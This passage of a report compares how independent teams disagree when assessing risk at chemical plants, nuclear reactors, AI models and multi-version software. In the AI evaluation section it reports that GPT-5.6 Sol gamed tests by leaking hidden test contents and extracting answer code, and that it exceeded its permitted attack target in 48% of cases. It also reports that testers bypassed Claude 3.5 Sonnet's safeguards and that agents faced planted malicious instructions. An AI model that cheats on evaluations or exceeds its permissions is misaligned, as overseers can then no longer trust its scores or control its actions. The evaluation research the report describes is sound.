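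Other differences were matters of judgement. The teams took failure rates from different databases, and sometimes took different numbers from the same one. Two teams used the same source for the refrigerated tank, but one classified it as a tank with a protective outer shell and chose a rupture frequency of 5.0 × 10⁻⁷ a year, while the other classified it as a full-containment tank and chose 1.0 × 10⁻⁸. Some teams counted ruptures at valves and flanges as pipe ruptures and others did not. Some adjusted the standard failure rates for vibration and corrosion.

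Lauridsen and colleagues attributed part of the disagreement to the exercise rather than to risk analysis, because the teams had had little contact with plant staff and some accident descriptions were ambiguous. The descriptions came from the team that counted failures and were poorly suited to estimating frequencies. The organisers therefore had the teams recalculate using the same assumptions, which were that every pipe was 10 metres long, three of the pipes were in use for 8,000 hours a year, and the plant received eight ships and ten trucks a year. The table gives the ratio of the highest estimate to the lowest before and after this change.

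| What ruptures | First estimates, per year | Ratio at first | Ratio with common values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck loading arm | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ to 3.7 × 10⁻³ | 25,000 | 14,000 |
| 10-inch pipe | 2.0 × 10⁻⁸ to 4.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 20,000 | 6 |
| 4-inch pipe from a pressurised tank | 3.4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 6,800 | 44 |
| Ship loading arm | 4.1 × 10⁻⁶ to 5.8 × 10⁻³ | 1,400 | 620 |
| Ship's tank | 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ to 5.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 250 | 250 |
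| Truck's tank | 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ to 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 150 | 3,100 |
| 20-inch pipe from the refrigerated tank | 8.8 × 10⁻⁷ to 9.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 100 | 15 |
| Refrigerated tank | 1.0 × 10⁻⁸ to 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 100 | 50 |
| 8-inch feed pipe | 5.0 × 10⁻⁶ to 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 42 | 26 |
| Pressurised tank | 5.0 × 10⁻⁷ to 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 26 | 33 |
| 4-inch pipe to the fertiliser plant | 5.9 × 10⁻⁵ to 7.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 12 | 19 |

The median ratio fell from about 150 to 44. Lauridsen and colleagues put the remaining spread at a factor of 10 to 100, except for the truck loading arm. In their figures, however, the estimates for the ship's tank and the ship loading arm still differed by factors of several hundred, and the spread grew for three accidents. One team's own estimate of the frequency for the truck's tank rose more than 600-fold, although that team had already assumed ten deliveries a year.

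For the truck loading arm, a single team caused most of the spread. It divided the accident into four causes: a mechanical break, a truck moving while connected, a defective flange and a badly connected one. Databases gave a rate only for the mechanical break, so the team guessed the other three, and those guesses accounted for most of its estimate. Without that team, the ratio would have been 40. Its high estimate may still be closer to the truth than one that relies on a database of mechanical failures, because it includes a guess for how often trucks drive off with the arm attached.

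### Agreement on the ranking

The teams agreed much more closely on which accidents were most and least likely. Of the six that estimated frequencies, four ranked the ship loading arm first, and the other two chose pipes. Lauridsen and colleagues report full agreement that the truck's tank was the least likely to rupture, although one team's original estimate was lower for the 10-inch pipe. After the recalculation, the team whose estimate had jumped 600-fold ranked the truck's tank among its four most likely accidents.

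Teams can agree on rankings but differ on frequencies because some are consistently more pessimistic than others. One ASSURANCE team gave the highest frequency for nine of the eleven accidents. If it overestimated all of them by a similar factor, its ranking would not change. The accidents also differed greatly in likelihood, which made the top and bottom of the list fairly easy to identify. A ranking helps a plant manager decide what to repair first, but a regulator needs the frequencies to decide whether a risk is below a legal limit.

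The team that counted failures reached nearly the opposite ranking. It rated ruptures of the truck loading arm and the truck's tank the most likely accidents, because it found that a single failure could cause the first and one or two could cause the second. It rated an accident with the ship loading arm among the least likely, because more than three independent failures would have to coincide. Lauridsen and colleagues object that the number of safeguards means little without judging how good each one is, since three valves that often stick may offer less protection than one that rarely does.

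### How far the gas spreads

When a ship's ammonia tank ruptures, part of the ammonia dissolves in the water and part evaporates. The teams' estimates of the share that evaporates ranged from 8% to 60%. Their estimates of the distance at which the gas would still kill 1% of people in calm, stable weather ranged from 65 metres to 10 kilometres.

For the refrigerated tank, the main problem was that teams interpreted "catastrophic rupture" differently. Some assumed that the tank vanished and released everything at once. Others assumed that the inner steel tank broke but the outer concrete wall held the liquid, so that ammonia escaped only by evaporation through the damaged roof. One team assumed that 40% of the roof broke. Lauridsen and colleagues rated every source of uncertainty in the project and gave the definition of the accident the highest score, above failure rates and computer models.

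These differences would have affected planning decisions. If a planner banned housing wherever the rupture of a pressurised tank would kill at least 1% of people, one team's results would imply a zone of 570 metres and another's 3,800 metres. Dutch planners instead used the yearly risk of death for someone who is always at the same spot. On average, the area where this risk exceeded one in 100,000 reached 125 metres from the plant according to one team and 1,310 metres according to another. For a risk of one in a million, the Dutch limit for new plants, the distances ranged from 820 to 1,676 metres, a factor of two, although the teams' estimates of accident frequencies differed by factors of thousands. The teams that calculated the risk of accidents with many deaths all found it above the Dutch limit, because the organisers had put so many people near the plant. Their estimates of the deaths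 in an accident with a frequency of one in 100,000 years still ranged from 20 to 2,000.

### A hydrogen filling station

A later European exercise gave its teams more freedom. *Benchmark Exercise on Risk Assessment Methods*, by Ham, Marangon and colleagues, describes how nine partners from seven countries analysed an imaginary hydrogen filling station near a school, shops and flats. In the first stage each partner used its usual methods, and the results came in such different forms that the organisers could hardly compare them. Some partners estimated how reliable the equipment was, some calculated only the effects of an explosion, and just two produced a complete analysis of the risk to the public.

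Two of the groups used a risk matrix, a grid that sorts accidents by likelihood and severity. One placed more than 20 accidents in the red zone, and the other placed all of its accidents in the green zone, meaning the station needed no further safety measures. The results differed partly because the groups had divided the grid's axes differently. But some inputs differed too, with the partners' estimates of the chance that escaping hydrogen does not ignite ranging from zero to 85%.

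For the second stage the partners agreed on four leaks, defining each one precisely, including the hole size and jet direction, and six partners calculated the effects. One leak was an 8-millimetre hole in a vessel at 450 bar inside the compressor building. The partners' release rates were between 0.83 and 1.37 kilograms a second, and their estimates of the mass of flammable gas were within a factor of three, but their explosion pressures ranged from 0.2 bar to 12 bar. At 0.3 bar an explosion destroys ordinary buildings. Ham and colleagues attribute the difference to assumptions about the strength of the walls, which the instructions had not specified. The partner with the lowest figure assumed that the walls would give way early and relieve the pressure, and the partner with the highest assumed that they were strong enough to contain it.

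More detailed computer models did not resolve the disagreement between the partners. Some used simple formulas and others simulated the flow of gas in three dimensions, but Ham and colleagues found that the results for gas dispersion did not clearly cluster by method.

Both exercises point to a trade-off in designing a comparison. When teams choose their own accidents and methods, their results include every kind of disagreement that would occur in practice, but nobody can explain the disagreements. Organisers can trace the causes if they fix the accidents, but then they don't test whether the teams would have thought of the right ones. ASSURANCE used both designs in turn, which is why its results explain more than those of the hydrogen exercise or its own predecessor.

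### How large the disagreement is

The thousandfold gaps between risk estimates that Rae and colleagues call common come from exercises in which different teams analyzed the same plant. The widest gap they report is a factor of a million, and they conclude that quantitative risk analysis is unreliable and therefore inaccurate.

In ASSURANCE, the largest spread in frequency was a factor of about 25,000, or between four and five orders of magnitude, and only four of the eleven accidents had a spread of more than three orders of magnitude. The teams shared the plant documents but chose their own failure rates, although Rae and colleagues suggest that they had all their data in common. Some teams also misunderstood how the plant ran. One spread fell from a factor of 20,000 to 6 once everyone used the same length and operating hours, which is evidence more of poor communication than of a poor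 method. Even so, the typical remaining spread was a factor of 44, which is large. By the reasoning set out earlier, when two teams' estimates differ that much, at least one is wrong by a factor of six or seven, even if both have the same facts about the plant.

### The dispute over harmonisation

The obvious remedy is to make all analysts use the same methods and data. Chemical companies in the European Union must submit risk analyses to the authorities, and Markert and colleagues thought it in Europe's interest that these should be as uniform as possible. Nuclear operators have made a stronger case. Karlsson, Frisk and Hultqvist (2014), in *BWR-club PSA Benchmarking*, compared the risk analyses of European boiling-water reactors and argue that, where an event has little or no data and could strongly affect the results, "harmonisation is vital in order to gain PSA acceptance". (PSA, probabilistic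 safety assessment, is another name for PRA.)

Their main example is a large leak from the bottom of the reactor vessel while the reactor is shut down for maintenance. Workers could cause one by dismantling a pump incorrectly, and few safeguards would then remain to prevent damage to the core. Twelve power plants with 17 reactors answered a questionnaire about such leaks. For reactors with external pumps, the plants assumed similar flows of about two tonnes of water a second, but their estimates of the leak's frequency ranged from 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ to 1.9 × 10⁻⁴ a year. One plant had counted only mechanical breaks, while the others had estimated human error. For leaks at the control-rod drives, the estimates ranged from 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.0 × 10⁻². In some analyses, leaks from the bottom of the vessel dominated the risk during shutdown, while other analyses left them out.

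The reactors were similar but not identical, so some of the differences between the analyses may reflect real differences between the reactors. Karlsson and colleagues argue convincingly that unjustified differences do harm, because operators use the analyses to decide which safety improvements to make first. If two nearly identical plants set different priorities only because their analysts follow different traditions, at least one of them is probably spending money on the wrong improvements.

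Teams can agree by adopting the same inputs without becoming any more accurate. In ASSURANCE, three of the six teams gave exactly the same frequency for the 8-inch feed pipe after the recalculation, 9.0 × 10⁻⁷ a year. Each had multiplied 10 metres by 8,000 hours out of 8,760 and by a rupture rate of about 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ per metre per year. Their agreement confirms the arithmetic but not the rupture rate. If that rate is ten times too low for this pipe, all three estimates are ten times too low. Similarly, if the 10-inch pipe really ran for only 20 hours a year, as one team had thought, the common value of 8,000 hours made every estimate for it 400 times too high, even though the estimates had come within a factor of six of one another.

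Harmonising methods also doesn't correct omissions that all the teams share. Karlsson and colleagues asked ten power plants how they had modelled the instruments that measure the water level in the reactor. The plants' lists of possible failures were largely alike. Karlsson and colleagues consider the worst case to be an instrument sticking at a particular reading in several channels at once, so that the safety systems don't respond when the water falls. Yet no plant had modelled a pressure sensor that sticks in this way. A common method based on existing practice would have repeated the omission.

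*Insights from PSA Comparison in Evaluation of EPR Designs* (Julin, Lehto and colleagues, 2014) describes how regulators from Finland, France, Britain and the United States compared four risk analyses of the EPR, a pressurised-water reactor. The estimated frequencies of core damage from faults inside the plant were close, between 3.0 × 10⁻⁷ and 6.2 × 10⁻⁷ a year, but the contributions to those totals were not. The figures for a medium-sized loss of coolant differed by a factor of 40, and a quarter of the Finnish total came from planned shutdowns, which did not appear as a separate item in the other three analyses. Some of this variation reflects real differences in design and in how far each project had progressed.

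The four analyses were also related. The Finnish and French ones were based on a 1999 analysis of the basic design, the American one drew on the Finnish one, and the British one drew on the other three. The analysts assumed in all four that no single cause would disable both the four main diesel generators and the two backups, because the two types were different enough. The results depend heavily on this assumption, since the loss of all six generators was one of the dominant routes to core damage. Suppose, for example, that the backups fail independently once in every 100 times that the main generators fail. If 5% of the failures that disable the main generators also disabled the backups, all six would be lost about six times as often as the analysts thought, and comparing the four totals would not reveal the error.

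Even among these related analyses, one disagreement coincided with an error. The British analysis put the frequency of core damage after the rupture of a single steam-generator tube at 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ a year, at least 25 times lower than the other three estimates. A later correction to the model raised the British estimate 28-fold, close to the French one. Julin and colleagues do not say that the comparison led to the correction, but a result so far from the others is an obvious place to look for errors. If the developers had adopted a common figure from the start, there would have been no such discrepancy to investigate.

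Much of the dispute comes from treating several kinds of harmonisation as one. Agreeing on what "catastrophic rupture" means removes a misunderstanding and has no drawback. Agreeing on how many hours a pipe runs improves the estimates if someone checks the figure at the plant. Using a common failure rate or model of human error makes analyses easier to compare, but it makes them more accurate only if the chosen rate or model is better than those it replaces. It also removes disagreement that might have exposed a mistake. Lauridsen and colleagues recommend that analysts define their accidents precisely and report their assumptions clearly enough for the authorities to evaluate them. They also advise anyone who wants to harmonise procedures to run a benchmark exercise first. Operators who followed this advice could still address much of Karlsson and colleagues' concern, because a regulator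 could see when a plant's analysis omitted human error and ask why.

### Comparing codes for the consequences of nuclear accidents

The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency compared computer codes that estimate how radiation from an accident would affect people outside the plant. Dang, Roewekamp and Bareith (2026), in *OECD/NEA Working Group on Risk Assessment (WGRISK)*, report that six organisations from five countries took part, each with a different code. The exercise began in late 2023, and the agency's nuclear safety committee endorsed the results in June 2026.

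The organisers kept the case simple so that differences between the codes would stand out. An imaginary plant on flat ground releases radioactive xenon, iodine and caesium from a stack for one hour. The participants calculated the effects in 12 kinds of weather and at 14 distances, from 183 metres to 100 kilometres. The codes agreed well about how the cloud spreads in unstable air, which mixes it quickly, and less well in stable air. They broadly agreed on the two main routes by which people receive a dose. They differed on long-term radiation from contaminated ground, and differed most on doses from food, because they use different assumptions about how radioactive material moves through the food chain. Estimates of the final health risk varied more than the intermediate results because they combined the differences from every earlier step.

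Some of the variation came from the codes' users, who interpreted the task differently or chose different settings. The participants reduced this variation by clarifying the instructions and running the calculations three times. Dang and colleagues suggest further exercises on the quantities that still vary most. Repeated rounds are a good way to remove misunderstandings, but participants who see one another's results between rounds may also drift towards a common answer simply because others gave it. The release was imaginary, so there is no measured dose that could distinguish these two effects. Lauridsen and colleagues note that modellers generally test physical models against experimental data. A code's predictions of how a cloud spreads can be tested this way, but its estimates of the dose from food after a severe accident, where the codes disagreed most, are much harder to check.

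## Tests of the same AI model by different evaluators

Since 2024 several evaluators have tested the same AI models and published their scores side by side. They can often explain a disagreement more precisely than engineers who analyse the same chemical plant can, because they can rerun a test with one setting changed. But the teams seldom worked separately, and they compared scores on tasks far more often than judgements about risk.

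### How separately the teams worked

Most of the joint exercises come from a group of government institutes founded in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (UK AISI, 2026). In a pilot, American, British and Singaporean teams ran Llama 3.1 405B, an open model, on three public benchmarks (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2025) covers a second exercise, on whether results change with the language of the test. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a third, held in 2025, on AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out a task in steps.

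In late 2024, the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) and its British counterpart (UK AISI) also jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) and OpenAI's o1 (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) before the developers released them.

| Exercise | Tasks | How the teams worked |
|---|---|---|
| Network pilot, 2024 | Same for all | Each team ran the tests itself, met the others weekly and later shared code |
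| US and UK tests, 2024 | Different in hacking | Each institute ran its own tests, with a common basic design for the agents |
| Network exercise on agents, 2025: hacking | Same for all | Institutes agreed on baseline settings, then each varied different ones |
| Network exercise on agents, 2025: fraud and data leaks | Same for all | Singapore ran the main tests, and other institutes graded the results in their own languages |

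In a blind comparison, each team would finish before learning anything about the others' results. The ASSURANCE teams came close to this in their first stage, but the AI institutes were trying to develop common methods and talked throughout. In the fraud exercise, two AI models graded the transcripts as well as the human graders. After feedback on the previous exercise, the organisers kept the models' verdicts off the human graders' sheet, which gave those graders some protection from influence.

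OpenAI and Anthropic ran their in-house tests on each other's models in the summer of 2025. The tests mainly covered behaviour, such as flattery and willingness to help with misuse, so the exchange provides little evidence of how well evaluators agree about dangerous capabilities.

### Faults in the test software

In the network's pilot, the three teams' first scores on GSM8K, a set of primary-school maths problems, differed by more than five percentage points, although all three had shown the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. Singapore's first score was 89.9%. The teams then exchanged code, read the transcripts together, and found that they had set different limits on the length of the model's reasoning and extracted its final answers in different ways. After corrections, the scores were 96.2% for Singapore, 94.8% for the UK and 96.4% for the US. About six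 in ten of the errors in Singapore's first result had come from the test rather than the model.

The comparison exposed the fault because the teams had used different code. If all three had used Singapore's original version, they would probably have agreed on a score of about 90% and had no reason to look further. The outlying British estimate for the EPR reactor was a similar case.

In the 2025 hacking exercise, UK AISI, the EU AI Office and an Australian team used the same tasks and code to test two open models, which Seah and colleagues label E and F. The tasks were the 40 puzzles of Cybench and 79 easier ones from the Intercode benchmark. A keyword search of the Intercode transcripts later found signs of a faulty test environment in 13% of Model E's failed attempts and 40% of Model F's. In one task, the virtual machine could not download a file that opened normally in a web browser, and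 both models failed all ten attempts. In another, the instructions called a file "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", which directly caused four failures in ten attempts.

Seah and colleagues note that the models could still have solved the affected tasks by other routes, and that more capable models probably would have. The scores may still be too low, and comparing the institutes' results would not have revealed this, because the institutes all ran the same tasks. They found these faults by reading transcripts, which a single team could have done.

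### Prompts, tools and settings

The pilot's second benchmark, SQuAD 2.0, tests reading comprehension and includes some questions with no answer. The three teams deliberately wrote different prompts for it. The US team gave detailed instructions on how to answer and asked for step-by-step reasoning, and the model scored 82.7. Singapore's team gave basic instructions and four worked examples, and the model scored 77.5. The UK team gave basic instructions and no examples, and the model scored 73.3. The margins of error for the US and UK scores were under half a point, so chance explains almost none of the gap between those two scores.

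All three scores are correct for the help the model received. An evaluator who wants to know what a model could do for an attacker should give the most weight to the highest score, because an attacker can also spend time improving prompts. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes suggests publishing the distribution of scores across several prompting strategies, which would show readers how much the score depends on the prompting.

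ARC-AGI-3 is a more extreme example, though it tests general reasoning rather than a dangerous capability. A model plays unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions and scores higher if it solves them in fewer moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two headline scores for the model, 62.7% and 99.9%. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, ran both tests but used a different harness for each. (A harness is the software that passes the task to the model and carries out its moves.) With the standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. With the Provider Adapter, which uses features OpenAI designed, the model also keeps its hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and the software condenses long conversations.

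The two headline scores also come from different settings for reasoning effort, which is how much the model reasons before it acts:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The model scored higher in the Provider Adapter than in the standard harness, by 36 points at maximum effort and 45 at high effort. Changing the reasoning effort moved the score by up to 45 points in the standard harness but by only three in the Provider Adapter. An evaluator who had tried only the Provider Adapter would have concluded that reasoning effort hardly affects the result. At maximum effort, the test also cost less in the Provider Adapter, about $17,300 compared with $26,100 in the standard harness.

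TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored with the standard harness. TNW had made the same comparison. OpenAI had already objected to the standard harness in July. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with OpenAI's harness, while no leading model had got past the first level on the official leaderboard.

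ARC Prize defends the standard harness as a consistent way to compare models from different companies, and now publishes both results. Consistency is a good reason to use that harness for ranking models. But in a dangerous-capability evaluation, the relevant harness is the one an attacker would choose, and an attacker has no reason to make a model discard its own reasoning. If a hacking test were as sensitive to the harness as ARC-AGI-3 is, an evaluator who used only a minimal harness could easily give false reassurance.

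Many changes have much smaller effects. In the 2025 hacking exercise, Model E succeeded in 67.5% of its attempts on Intercode with the standard prompt, and in 62.0% and 62.8% with two prompts that asked for more structured reasoning. The prompt had no statistically significant effect in an analysis of all the variations. Doubling the limit on how much text a model could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (short pieces of text), produced almost no extra successes.

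When the institutes removed the tool for running Python programs, the scores again did not change significantly. Python itself remained on the virtual machine, and the models found ways to start it from the command line. On Intercode, Model E then used 13 times as many tokens as before, and Model F used 120 times as many. With a tighter token limit, the same change might have caused them to fail many more tasks.

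When the institutes raised the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, from 0.55 to 1.15, Model E's average score on Intercode fell by about 39%, while Model F's hardly changed. (The paper's list of key findings swaps the two models, which contradicts its own analysis.) Seah and colleagues suspect the difference came from two other settings that kept Model F from choosing very unlikely words but were effectively switched off for Model E. If so, running both models at the same temperature did not give them the same test conditions.

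The choice of benchmark affected the scores more than any of these settings. With the standard prompt, Model E succeeded in 67.5% of attempts on Intercode but only 10.5% on Cybench, although both benchmarks consist of hacking puzzles. If one evaluator ran only Intercode and another ran only Cybench, the first could describe the model as fairly competent and the second as nearly useless, even if neither evaluator's software had any faults.

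Giving a model hints after it fails a task can show whether it lacked the skill or only the right idea. US AISI and UK AISI report that British testers did this with some of the tasks that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had failed. In one task, a tester supplied the correct attack strategy and the outline of a program, and the model still could not write a working attack. This is stronger evidence of inability than more unaided failures would be, because it rules out the possibility that the model had only missed the strategy.

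### Which version the evaluator can test

Evaluators may reach different results because they have access to different versions of a model. US AISI and UK AISI tested an early version of o1 that often made mistakes when it called tools or formatted its output. They changed their prompts and added simple ways for the model to recover from errors, but they warn that a version better adapted to using tools might have scored higher. Another evaluator might therefore get different results from the released model, and both sets of results could be correct.

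Access also affects what an evaluator can notice. When METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it could read the model's raw reasoning. That probably made it easier to recognise when the model had succeeded by cheating, which greatly affected the model's score.

Outsiders cannot see some disagreements between evaluators because one side does not publish its results. US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* gives only American results for biology because the British institute withheld its own. The American team found that the model performed well below human experts on most of the questions, but outsiders cannot tell whether the British team would have agreed.

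### What counts as a success

METR measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a person would need to do a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is not how long the model can keep running. METR (2026) obtained three very different values for GPT-5.6 Sol from one set of test runs because the model often cheated. In one task, it hid code in its early submissions to reveal the contents of the secret tests, and in another, it extracted source code that described the expected answer.

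| How METR treats the cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discards them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

Across the scoring rules, the highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. The upper limit of the confidence interval for METR's usual rule is eight times the lower limit, so in this case the estimate varied more with the choice of scoring rule than within the stated sampling error.

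Each rule can mislead. Counting cheating as failure underestimates the model if it could have solved the task honestly, and counting cheating as success overestimates the model if it could not. Discarding the attempts would be fair if the model cheated equally often on tasks it could and could not solve, but it may well be more likely to cheat when it is stuck. Discarding them also left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. METR does not regard any of the three values as a robust measurement.

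The rule should depend partly on the purpose of the evaluation. METR wants to know what software work the model can do, and breaking into the test does not demonstrate that. An evaluator of hacking ability might judge the same attempt differently, because that evaluator is trying to detect skill at finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems.

A similar question arises for honest attempts when a model gets several tries. US AISI gave o1 ten attempts at each of the 40 Cybench tasks. The model solved 45% of the tasks at least once, but only 35% of its individual attempts succeeded. The higher figure is more relevant if an attacker can retry freely, and the lower one if a failed attempt would alert the defenders. The choice of figure can affect the results on a large part of a benchmark. On Intercode, Model E succeeded in some attempts and failed in others on 39 of the 79 tasks, and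 Model F did so on 45.

Graders in the fraud and data-leak exercise had to judge whether each agent had behaved safely, because the tasks had no hidden answer to find. Depending on the language, one AI grader disagreed with the human graders on 15% to 36% of tasks and the other on 23% to 41%. The AI graders were usually more lenient. For example, some agents began a malicious task and then paused to ask for clarification. Human graders failed these agents for partly complying, but some AI graders passed them because they had not finished the task. Human graders also disagreed with one another about borderline tasks, such as whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name.

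A high pass rate in that exercise did not always mean a safer model. In tests of data leaks, Model B's pass rate was eight points higher in Farsi than in English. Canadian researchers examined the transcripts and found many more failed tool calls in Farsi. They suspect the model was worse at following the malicious instructions planted in its files, and expect it to become less safe as its Farsi improves. Several teams could have agreed on the pass rate and all misread it as evidence of better safeguards.

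### How much is chance

The American and British hacking results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 seem to conflict. Each institute compared the new model with the best of the older or rival models that it had tested, and counted a task as solved if the model succeeded at least once in ten attempts:

| Hacking tasks | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
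| US: Cybench | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| UK: level of a technical non-expert | 90% | 82% | 79% | 90% |
| UK: level of a security apprentice | 36% | 29% | 46% | 46% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet was slightly behind its best rival in the American test and ahead in both British tests, whereas o1 led in the American test and trailed on the easier British tasks.

These differences amount to one task in each test. On Cybench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 13 of the 40 tasks and its best rival solved 14. At the apprentice level in the British test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved five of 14 and its rival solved four.

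The o1 results differ by a little more. The model solved four more of the 40 Cybench tasks than its best rival, a lead of 10 percentage points. If we treat the tasks as a random sample and the two models' results as independent, the standard error of that lead is about 11 points. On the easier British tasks, o1 trailed by about 10 points, with a standard error of about nine. Both models attempted the same tasks, so the true standard errors are probably smaller, but the figures are weak evidence that the institutes disagree.

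More attempts at the same tasks would reduce only part of this uncertainty. In the 2025 exercise, the uncertainty in the success rate fell over the first five attempts per task and then levelled off. Running the same 40 puzzles a hundred times each would measure performance on those puzzles very precisely, but a different 40 could still give a different result. US AISI and UK AISI add that their error bars do not cover changes in the agent's design. Amendola found the same kind of omission in the nuclear teams' error ranges.

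### From scores to judgements about risk

None of these joint exercises gave several teams the same threat model (a description of who might attack, how and why) and then compared their final risk estimates. ASSURANCE did the equivalent for an ammonia store. US AISI and UK AISI explicitly decline to treat their results as an indication of whether a model is safe to release.

The institutes did agree that Claude 3.5 Sonnet's safeguards could be bypassed. The American testers got past them in most cases with publicly known methods, and the British testers did so routinely with a mixture of public and private ones. Either result was enough to show that the safeguards could fail, and having both adds evidence that the weakness was not limited to one set of methods. OpenAI reports that both institutes have since helped test its safeguards against biological misuse.

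METR's assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol came closer to a second opinion on risk, because METR applied a threshold from OpenAI's safety framework. METR concluded that the model did not reach the Critical level for AI self-improvement, but its time-horizon results were too uncertain to support that conclusion. It relied instead on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. If those scores were too low, both OpenAI and METR could underestimate the model. OpenAI also had the right to review METR's post before publication, although METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result.

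The two organisations' evidence about the model's tendency to break rules is more independent. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same type of agent. OpenAI later built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond the target it has permission to attack. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases. The tasks and the forms of misconduct were different, so a fault in one test would not easily explain the result of the other. However, METR believes that the wording of prompts and instructions can change how often a model cheats, so neither rate is a fixed property of the model.

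Organisers could compare risk judgements without running new tests by giving several teams the same transcripts, scores and attack scenario and asking each how likely severe harm would be over the next year. They could then fix the inputs one at a time, as in ASSURANCE, to find where the estimates diverge. As with the experts Murray and colleagues consulted, the largest differences might concern factors that no test of the model measures, such as the number of attackers.

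## Experiments on whether independent teams make the same mistakes

Teams that analyse the same chemical plant or test the same AI model can measure how far they disagree, but without a reference value they can't count how often they are wrong together. Software engineers can count these joint failures by having several teams write a program to the same specification, running every version on the same inputs and comparing the outputs with those of a trusted program.

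Engineers wanted this count because some safety systems depend on it. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, a computer runs all the versions, and the system uses the output that most of them give. If two versions each fail on one input in 1,000 and their failures are independent, they fail together on one input in a million. Airbus used two separately written programs to control the slats and flaps of its A310.

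### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested the assumption with 27 programs. Students at the University of Virginia wrote nine of them, and students at the University of California at Irvine wrote the other 18. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a possible missile. Knight and Leveson first corrected ambiguities in the specification that an earlier experiment had exposed, and they told the students not to discuss the project with one another. Each finished program had to pass a different set of 200 random test cases, because a common set would have removed the same faults from all of them.

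The reference value came from a 28th program, which researchers had already run on several million cases. Knight and Leveson ran all the programs on a million new random cases. They counted a failure whenever a program crashed or any of its 241 results differed from the reference.

Most of the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on 9,656 cases, just under 1%. At these individual failure rates, two or more independent programs would have failed together on about 126 cases. The actual number was 1,255:

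| Programs that failed on the same case | Number of cases |
|---|---|
| 2 | 551 |
| 3 | 343 |
| 4 | 242 |
| 5 | 73 |
| 6 | 32 |
| 7 | 12 |
| 8 | 2 |

Three or more programs failed together on 704 cases, where independence predicts fewer than one. Knight and Leveson tested the total with the statistic

z = (K − nP) / √(nP(1 − P))

where n is the number of cases, P is the chance under independence that at least two programs fail on a case, and K is the number of cases on which at least two did. It gives the distance between the actual and expected counts in standard deviations. A value above 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level, and the value was 100.51.

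Students at different universities still made the same mistakes. One Virginia program failed on 323 cases and one Irvine program on 936. If these failures were independent, the two programs would probably never have failed on the same case, but the Irvine program failed on all 323 cases where the Virginia program did.

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults, and about half of them involved two or more programs. For example, the programs had to check whether three points lay on a straight line, which is true if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student forgot about 180. This mistake caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, all 37 on cases where the first also failed. Four students compared angles by comparing their cosines, which is correct in theory but goes wrong in borderline cases because computers round numbers. That fault caused between 71 and 206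 failures in each program but made programs fail together on only eight cases. Knight and Leveson blame gaps in the students' knowledge of geometry and numerical analysis, not the specification.

The extra versions still helped. A single program failed on 0.07% of cases on average, and a majority vote among three programs failed on 0.004%, about 17 times less often. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed on only about 0.0001%. These are averages, and Littlewood, Popov and Strigini point out in *Modelling software design diversity* (2001) that some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

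### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students argued that Knight and Leveson had tested a casual classroom exercise, and that a rigorous development process would have removed most of the faults. In UCLA's own experiment with six programs, programmers removed 82 faults before accepting the programs, and only one pair of those faults was identical.

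Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990) that identical faults are the wrong thing to count. Many of the joint failures in their own experiment came from faults that looked unrelated, sometimes in different parts of the programs. The UCLA team published no failure rates and did not test for independence, so its results did not contradict Knight and Leveson's. UCLA's 64-page specification also prescribed the algorithms, which left the programs little room to differ.

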